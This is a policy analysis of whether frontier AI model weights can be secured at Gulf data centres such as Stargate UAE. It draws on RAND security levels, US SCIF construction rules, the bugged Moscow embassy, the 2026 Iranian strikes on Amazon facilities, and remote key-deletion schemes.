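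RAND's summary lists restricted physical access among the design's constraints but does not discuss which country the facility should be in. The commercial case for putting it in the Gulf would be weak. Brookings explains that companies like to run inference close to their users because it shortens the wait for an answer. A facility whose answers are delayed, and sometimes never sent, gains nothing from being close to users, so it could just as well be in the United States.

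### The embassy in Moscow

Workers from a host state can compromise a building meant to keep secrets from that state, as the United States learned in Moscow. In 1979 work began on a new American embassy office block there, under an agreement that Soviet workers would do much of the construction. They cast the concrete columns, beams and floor slabs off site, where no Americans were watching. By 1985 US inspectors had found so much listening equipment in the structure that Washington stopped the work and sent the Soviet workers away.

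The Soviet builders had built the bugging equipment into the concrete, so inspectors could never be sure they had found all of it. President Reagan recommended demolition in 1988. In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador what he described as the plans of the bugging system, but US officials still did not trust the building. After long arguments in Congress, the State Department replaced the top two floors with four new ones. Americans with security clearances did the work, using materials shipped from the United States. The embassy moved into the building in 2000, 21 years after construction began.

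The comparison between Moscow and Abu Dhabi has limits. The Soviet Union was America's main adversary and expected to be spied on in return, while the UAE is a military partner with a great deal to lose. The Moscow bugs also collected conversations and text, which amount to far less data than a set of model weights. But a hidden sensor in a data centre would only need to pick up a decryption key. Khazna's contractors have had free access to Stargate UAE's first two buildings since the foundations were laid. Nobody has reported any bugs there, but an inspection that found none would be weaker evidence of their absence than it seems.

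The Americans' eventual remedy is more encouraging. They did sensitive work on the floors that their own people had built and used the lower floors for everything else, so they did not have to make the whole building trustworthy.

### US rules for secure rooms abroad

The requirements that US agencies now follow would have ruled out most of what happened in Moscow. They appear in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) technical specifications for ICD 705, which have separate chapters on SCIFs outside the United States. These chapters bind government agencies and their contractors but not OpenAI. They are still the best guide to what an SL5 building abroad would involve, because both RAND's SL5 benchmark and the Task Force's draft borrow from ICD 705.

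The rules become stricter as the threat of technical spying rises. The State Department rates that threat in each country, and ODNI sorts buildings into three categories based on the rating and on how vulnerable the building is. The ratings, including those for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, are secret.

| Rule outside embassy compounds | Low or medium threat | High or critical threat |
|---|---|---|
| Who closes up walls and does other finishing work | Americans with Secret clearance | Americans with Top Secret clearance |
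| Share of materials that cleared Americans may pick at random from general stock, without inspecting each item | Up to 35 per cent | Up to 25 per cent |
| When surveillance of uncleared workers starts | With the SCIF itself or its main utilities | Earlier, with work on certain areas next to the SCIF |
| Search for hidden devices after new construction | If the responsible official requires it | Mandatory for the most exposed buildings |

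American citizens and firms do the general construction too, although officials can approve foreign builders on military sites. Workers from a country with a critical rating can't take part at all. If the State Department gave the UAE that rating, Emiratis could not work on a SCIF there.

Uncleared workers can still lay pipes and main cables, but specially trained Americans with Top Secret clearance watch them. These surveillance technicians know the building trades well enough to notice when a worker does something the job doesn't require. They must also be present when anyone fills in a trench.

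Materials get similar attention. The builders get anything that inspectors can't fully examine from an American supplier or another approved source, or cleared Americans buy it off the shelf from a randomly chosen local supplier. The buyers give no warning and don't reveal what it is for. They also avoid returning to the same shop, because a foreign intelligence service could notice the pattern and tamper with the stock. Shipments travel with a courier or in a container that reveals tampering. If the courier loses sight of an escorted shipment, even because a customs officer in Abu Dhabi takes a crate into another room for ten minutes, the builders can't use it.

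Cleared American guards control the entrances to the construction site. Local guards may search bags and toolboxes, but only under a cleared American's supervision, and they can't enter the site unescorted. Once a SCIF is in use, ODNI distinguishes between secrets locked in approved safes and "open storage". A running server with decrypted weights in its memory is much closer to open storage, because it can't be locked in a safe while it's running. ODNI wants agencies to avoid open storage wherever the threat is high. Where they allow it, cleared Americans have to be present around the clock and respond to an alarm within five minutes.

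Converting an existing building would be especially difficult. When an agency extends a SCIF into space that it has not controlled at the Secret level, ODNI requires "maximum demolition" of that space first. At Stargate UAE, this would mean stripping back finished halls before cleared Americans rebuilt them, and the Moscow embassy case suggests that even the bare concrete would be suspect. IAPS says that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and sometimes impossible to add later. The 4 gigawatts of the campus that G42 has yet to build are therefore a better place to try to reach the highest level.

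Cost alone would probably not prevent a Gulf site from reaching the highest level. *UFC 4-010-05* (2013), a US military construction guide that has since been cancelled, warned that SCIFs overseas could cost significantly more, mainly because of the rules on who may build them and who may enter the site. But Stargate's first two buildings are estimated to cost $7.6 billion, and most of that is presumably for equipment, so higher construction costs would raise the total by a smaller proportion. Finding enough builders with security clearances might be a bigger obstacle than cost. More than 5,000 people were working on the Abu Dhabi site in late 2025, and few Americans have both a Top Secret clearance and experience in finishing trades such as plastering.

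### Bases, joint facilities and data embassies

The Moscow embassy is the famous failure, but the United States routinely keeps secrets abroad. It has SCIFs in embassies and on military bases, and ODNI's rules for critical-threat countries suggest that agencies work there too. A secure American room in Abu Dhabi is therefore possible. It is harder to say whether the same methods would work at an industrial site that the host partly owns.

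Pine Gap, the Australian base that Egan cites as a model, is larger than a secure room and does far more. It works largely because Australians hold senior posts there and their government shares in the intelligence, so Australia has little reason to steal anything. The United States has no such relationship with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, and selling them access to American models is a weaker substitute.

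The nearest local equivalent would be a US-controlled area on a military base. American forces already operate from Al Dhafra air base near Abu Dhabi. A base would already have guards and access rules, and ODNI lets officials replace some of the usual construction surveillance on US military installations if they consider the risk acceptable. However, a business that serves hospitals and schools is unlikely to operate from a military base.

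Another possibility is a "data embassy", a data centre that has some of an embassy's legal protection. Estonia has kept copies of important government databases in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty between the two countries. Luxembourg's officials can't enter the Estonian part of the data centre without permission, and they can't search or seize what is in it. Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft law in April 2025 that would offer similar arrangements to foreign governments and, in some cases, companies.

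Such a treaty would help most against legal orders. An Emirati ministry could no longer use an ordinary warrant to send inspectors into the server hall or to tell local managers to keep quiet about it. The treaty could also allow American guards to carry weapons and bar customs officers from opening sealed crates of servers.

But a treaty doesn't detect a hidden sensor or stop a bribed technician. The Soviet Union bugged the US embassy in Moscow even though it was entitled to diplomatic protection. A host that steals in secret is already prepared to break the law, and immunity would only make getting caught more embarrassing. Estonia's treaty also protects a government's data. Because OpenAI's weights belong to a company, the US government would need to negotiate on OpenAI's behalf or take formal responsibility for the site.

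### What money can buy

The table applies the main SL5 requirements to a new building on a Gulf campus. The verdicts are estimates based on the draft standard, ODNI's rules and what the Gulf companies have disclosed.

| Requirement | Verdict for a Gulf campus | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network with double encryption between sites | Achievable with money | The site can't serve the public |
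| Weight enclave in one building, running only signed code | Achievable with money | Slower work for researchers |
| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Achievable with money | Leaves room for very few users |
| Shielded rooms and racks | Achievable with money | Much harder in a finished building |
| Trusted builders and materials | Only if the host gives up control | Local contractors and customs |
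| American guards at every entrance | Only if the host gives up control | Permission to carry weapons and use force |
| Two fully vetted people always present, and no unescorted technicians | Only if the host gives up control | G42's staff would lose free access to part of their own building |
| Protection from secret legal orders | Only if the host gives up control | Needs a treaty |
| Power, cooling and fire systems that can't be used for spying | Partly achievable with money | The draft has no settled rule on shared systems |
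| Vetting that can withstand a hostile state | Unsolved for companies anywhere | May need government clearances |
| Chips that resist physical attack | Unsolved anywhere | Chipmakers need years |
| Reliable screening of incoming data for attacks on the model | Unsolved anywhere | Skilled attackers can evade current methods |

The last of these matters more for meeting SL5, as the Task Force defines it, than for preventing weight theft, because the Task Force's draft also covers sabotage. Poisoned data could alter a model without anyone copying it. Even without that row, two problems would remain that no Gulf government could solve through generosity.

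The US government could do more about both. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach SL5. NIST (2026) included the Task Force's draft in the programme for a July workshop, alongside a separate RAND standard for SL3. The government could help with vetting in particular, but its help with clearances would be most useful for American staff.

The requirements in the middle rows are a political matter, and the UAE could agree to all of them now. Its police then couldn't enter a building on its own soil, its companies couldn't service it, and its customs officers couldn't inspect its supplies. Governments accept such limits for embassies and military bases, but usually for another government and on a small plot. The UAE is unlikely to want them for a 10-square-mile campus that it promotes as a national achievement.

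### Is SL4 attainable?

SL4 avoids several of these obstacles. RAND's 2024 benchmark does not require a fully isolated network or an ICD 705 building for SL4, and it allows a model to serve users. A company could already meet the SL4 rules on third parties and security staff and build the required hardware limit on outgoing data. To comply with the ban on third-party access in the Gulf, the American operator would need an inner hall that only its own staff could enter, even for repairs. Its staff would also have to supervise the hall's construction.

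Confidential computing is more of a problem, because chipmakers do not yet promise the resistance to physical attack that the benchmark requires. Irregular, an AI security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, describes the technology as allowing cloud services "where no party needs to trust another". Today's chips do not meet that goal.

On a strict reading of the benchmark, this could mean that nobody can reach SL4 yet, in Texas or anywhere else. But the levels are about outcomes, and a site could achieve the outcome SL4 requires by keeping attackers out of the room. That is easier to believe of a site in Texas than of one in Abu Dhabi, where it depends on the inner hall, on cameras that send their recordings straight to the United States, and on machines that erase their keys when somebody forces the door.

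The limit on outgoing data is the other serious obstacle. At RAND's suggested rate, about 25 kilobits per second for a 2-terabyte model, one connection could serve about 16 people at a time at 50 tokens per second each. An installation with 100,000 chips would have roughly 1,400 racks. If each rack had its own connection at that rate, the installation could serve about 22,000 people at once, but a thief with access to every connection could copy all the weights in about five days.

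A looser limit might be defensible, perhaps with hardware to check that only text leaves the building. Compressing the answers would also help a little. But at close to the suggested rate, SL4 isn't compatible with a mass-market service in any country. Requiring it for OpenAI's public service in the UAE would demand something OpenAI probably can't do in Texas either.

SL4 looks attainable in the Gulf for a service with a limited number of users, such as a few ministries or approved companies, provided the operator controls its own hall. Its protection would be more convincing against Chinese or Russian intelligence than against the host state. For a service with millions of users, a site could adopt most of the SL4 measures and still not meet the requirements for outgoing data.

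### A small enclave

Many of these difficulties grow with size, so a small SL5 enclave is more plausible than an SL5 campus. The enclave would not need much equipment. Each GB300 processor has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a rack of 72 has more than 20 terabytes, enough for several copies of a 2-terabyte model. Ten racks would use about 1.4 megawatts, less than 1 per cent of the power planned for Stargate's first two buildings.

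A building for ten racks is also closer in scale to the secure rooms that US agencies already know how to build abroad. A small crew of cleared Americans could build it, and its materials would fit into a manageable number of sealed containers. It would be easier to run, too. If 1 per cent of processors fail each year, an enclave with 720 would need about seven replacements a year, while an installation with 100,000 would need about three a day. Each replacement would require escorts, an inspection of the new part and the destruction of the old one.

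The enclave would have to be physically separate from the rest of the campus. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, point out that when companies share a data centre, an attacker can walk in and plant a device near another tenant's machines. Emirati-run halls sharing a wall with the enclave would create the same opportunity. The draft standard doesn't specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. In the Gulf, the cautious choice is a separate building with its own power and cooling, preferably on embassy grounds or a military base.

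With these measures, a small enclave could probably match the physical protection that the US government gives its own Top Secret material in the same city. It would not meet the Task Force's standard for SL5 until suitable chips were available and someone had solved the vetting problem, so 2028 or 2029 is an optimistic date. Under RAND's less demanding reading, an isolated facility with fixed software might qualify sooner if its builders could keep the host state out.

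Few customers would want such an enclave, because it would be far too small for frontier training and too slow and isolated for ordinary use. One plausible user in the Gulf is an American military headquarters that needs a model even when its links to the United States are down. The enclave would also protect only the models that stay inside it. If the developer ran the same model in an ordinary data hall nearby, a thief would target that copy instead.

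## Do the levels cover war damage and seizure?

RAND's levels measure protection against theft, not war damage, so a missile could destroy a site that fully meets SL4. An American base may be the safest place in the Gulf to protect weights from theft, but it is also a likely missile target. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran has since fired at American bases and data centres in neighbouring countries. The levels do cover soldiers seizing the weights, but not a government taking over a running service.

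### The strikes of 2026

The first hit on a data centre came on 1 March. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* quotes Amazon's notice that "objects" had struck one of its buildings in the UAE and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn it back on. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that Amazon later confirmed direct hits on two data centres in the UAE and damage to one in Bahrain, where a drone had landed nearby.

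Cloud customers usually guard against failures by spreading their work over several "availability zones", groups of data centres meant not to fail together. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, a copy of Amazon's status notices, lists two of the three zones in the UAE as significantly impaired. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual backups failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

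On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strike, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Its whole Bahrain region was still offline. By then, most customers had moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

In April Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and other US companies and warned their employees to leave their workplaces, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). That month Iran's armed forces also released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight", according to a Reuters article in The Straits Times. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the cluster is near Al Dhafra air base,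 which has come under attack.

The United States and Iran reached a deal in June, but fighting resumed in July. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot found no independent confirmation the next day, but Just Security soon reported a new strike on Amazon in Bahrain as fact. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region was already offline, so the outage is not evidence for or against a new strike.

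Iran paused its attacks later in July, but the war was still going on in early December, according to Arab News' *Leaders at Doha Forum voice frustration* (2026). Saudi sites are at risk too. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, were targeting Riyadh that same week, according to *Middle East War* by Nandkeolyar, Pavithran and colleagues (2026).

The danger of attack may outlast this war. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie analysis of the Gulf deals, expects attacks on data centres to become more common as AI becomes more important. RAND warned in 2024 that foreign armed forces might attack frontier models that became important to national security.

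### The revised campus plan

In September 2026 Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus. Four of its six sources expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile site. Officials were considering putting some of the data centres underground, and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. It probably includes blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling as well.

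Stargate UAE's first gigawatt was expected to stay at its current site, with some added protection from air attack. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or what the changes would cost. G42 said work was "progressing as planned" and the details were under continuous review. The Reuters report and G42's statement could both be true, since the reported changes mostly affect capacity that G42 has not yet built.

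### What dispersal does to weight security

The reported changes are about missiles, so we can only infer their effect on theft. Dispersal probably makes theft easier if every site holds the same weights, because a thief needs only one copy. If each site has an independent 5 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft across five sites is about 23 per cent.

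Keeping each site at the same standard also takes more people. The draft SL5 standard calls for two fully vetted staff to be present at all times. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave, so this rule alone would require about ten people at one site and fifty at five. Each site would also need its own guards, inspected building materials and shielded enclosure, since a weight enclave can't extend over several buildings. Connecting all five sites directly to one another would require ten protected links.

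A data centre inside a mountain has few entrances to guard, and the rock blocks some stray signals, but inspectors can't easily examine a tunnel wall that local contractors have lined with concrete. Air defences would probably bring Emirati military staff and radio equipment close to the building, which would give the UAE a good excuse for having antennas there. At Stargate UAE, the added protection could mean more construction around finished halls, which the American operators would need to watch.

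A developer could avoid much of this by keeping its newest weights at one Gulf site and using the others for older models or customers' own work. If a missile hit that site, the developer could send requests to Europe or the United States, where OpenAI already runs the same service, so it would not need more copies of the weights in the Gulf. This would not suit customers who chose the UAE to keep all processing in the country.

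### Evacuation, legal orders and a break in relations

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that governments hosting large data centres "could in principle expropriate the datacenters" and use the AI inside for their own ends. He is less worried about this than about China, and he accepts that such sites could help democracies compete with it. But he advises caution about very large sites in countries with weaker legal protections.

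A government that seizes a working data centre gets both the model and the chips to run it, whereas someone who steals a model still has to find chips. The government could use the model there, so a cap on outgoing data would not help. The harm from a seizure therefore depends partly on the size of the site, even though a single rack is enough to expose the weights.

An evacuation could give the host similar access without any hostile decision. Amazon said it was putting the safety of its personnel first during the recovery in Bahrain, which is the right priority. But a data centre that relies on vetted Americans to watch its machines loses that protection when they leave, and Emirati firefighters, police and soldiers might then have good reasons to enter. Returning staff would have to assume that someone might have altered any server left unwatched, and either inspect it thoroughly or replace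 it.

War damage can also leave an owner unable to control the data stored at a site. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a notice from a database company that uses Amazon's cloud, reported that work hosted in Bahrain was not running and that nobody could modify it, move it or back it up. A command to delete a file would presumably have failed too. Amazon has not suggested that anyone took data from the damaged buildings, but a developer in that position could not count on wiping its drives after a strike and would have to rely on encryption already in place.

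Keeping the keys abroad protects against a host government ordering access to them, but emergency arrangements can undermine that protection. RAND heard from experts that even well-protected systems may give a few people "break glass" access to all the keys, for legal or administrative reasons or for emergencies. A company might be tempted to give its managers in Abu Dhabi such access in case a war cuts them off from California, but the host government could then pressure those managers to use it.

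The host government could instead order the company to keep the service running. Managers in California could ignore the order, but their colleagues in Abu Dhabi might face arrest. The company therefore needs to get its staff to safety before it has to choose between protecting them and protecting the weights.

Relations could also worsen slowly. *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (Nakhoul, 2026) reported in June that the war had "deeply shaken" Gulf confidence in American protection. Just Security described growing frustration among Emirati leaders before Washington eased its chip rules in July. A slow break would be easier to manage, because the developer could stop sending new models, and the models already in the country would lose most of their lead within months. The most dangerous period is the first few hours of a sudden break, when the newest weights are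 still in memory.

### Would remote key deletion be enough?

The companies do not appear to have published any plan for deleting keys at Gulf sites, so outsiders can only infer how well deletion would work. That depends on where the weights are when the crisis begins.

| State of the weights | Would deleting the developer's key protect them? |
|---|---|
| Encrypted on a drive, with the key held only abroad | Yes, even if someone takes the drive |
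| In a server that has lost power | Usually, because its memory clears; a skilled attacker may recover traces by freezing the memory chips |
| In a running server, with the link to the developer working | Only if the developer also orders the server to erase its memory, and the order works |
| In a running server, with the link cut | No, unless the server erases itself |
| Already copied, along with the key | No |

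The developer has to send a second command to a running server, and an intruder who plans ahead will cut the network cable before it arrives. Cutting the power, as firefighters did at Amazon's building, would protect the weights better than a key deletion that never reached the machine.

The best remedy is probably a timer. Each server would need new permission from the United States every few minutes and would erase the weights if none arrived. This would work whether a soldier or a missile had cut the cable. A false alarm would do little harm, because an encrypted copy could stay on a local drive and only the key would need to be sent again.

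Such a timer has two weaknesses. An intruder would still have those few minutes with a running machine, and could try to interfere with the timer. RAND lists attacks that disrupt a chip's clock or voltage to make it skip instructions. These take specialist skills, but a government that had planned the seizure could have specialists ready. The timer also stops the service whenever the connection fails, which is likely in a war, and this rules it out for a military headquarters that needs the model most when its links are down. The headquarters would instead need people on site with the authority and means to destroy the weights, as embassies have for secret papers.

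Remote deletion is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Combined with a timer and keys held abroad, it should protect an ordinary commercial service against sudden seizure by a government without specialist skills. It can't undo an earlier secret theft, and the host would still have the chips. At Stargate UAE, G42 probably owns the chips anyway and could run another model on them.

### The case for a separate standard

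Adding war damage and seizure to the RAND level to make a single number would hide conflicts between protecting the weights and keeping the service running. Extra copies in the Gulf keep a service running after a strike but give thieves more targets. A timer protects the weights but makes the service less reliable. A buyer or regulator needs to see these choices separately.

Customers and providers can mostly settle availability in their contracts. An outage in Abu Dhabi harms customers there much more than it harms American security, and a ministry or hospital can decide how long it could manage without a model. The strikes on Amazon suggest that customers should ask how many sites one attack could disable, and whether their backups are outside the region.

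Crisis control needs a written standard, because a failure would affect people who never signed the contract. It could set four requirements:

- People outside the host country can stop the service and order the weights erased, without the host's consent.
- Servers erase the weights within a fixed time after losing contact.
- The operator rehearses an evacuation regularly, including one in which the links have failed.
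- No server that was left unwatched receives a key again until American staff have inspected it.

An operator could meet most of these requirements with less disruption than SL5 would cause, and they would be useful at any security level. An inspector could also judge evidence from a drill more easily than a claim about which spies a site could stop.

The UAE could reasonably object that the same controls would let an American company, acting on its own or on US government orders, switch off AI services in Emirati ministries and hospitals. The Emirati government could keep its essential services on downloadable models, which nobody abroad can switch off, and use closed American models for work that could stop for a few days.
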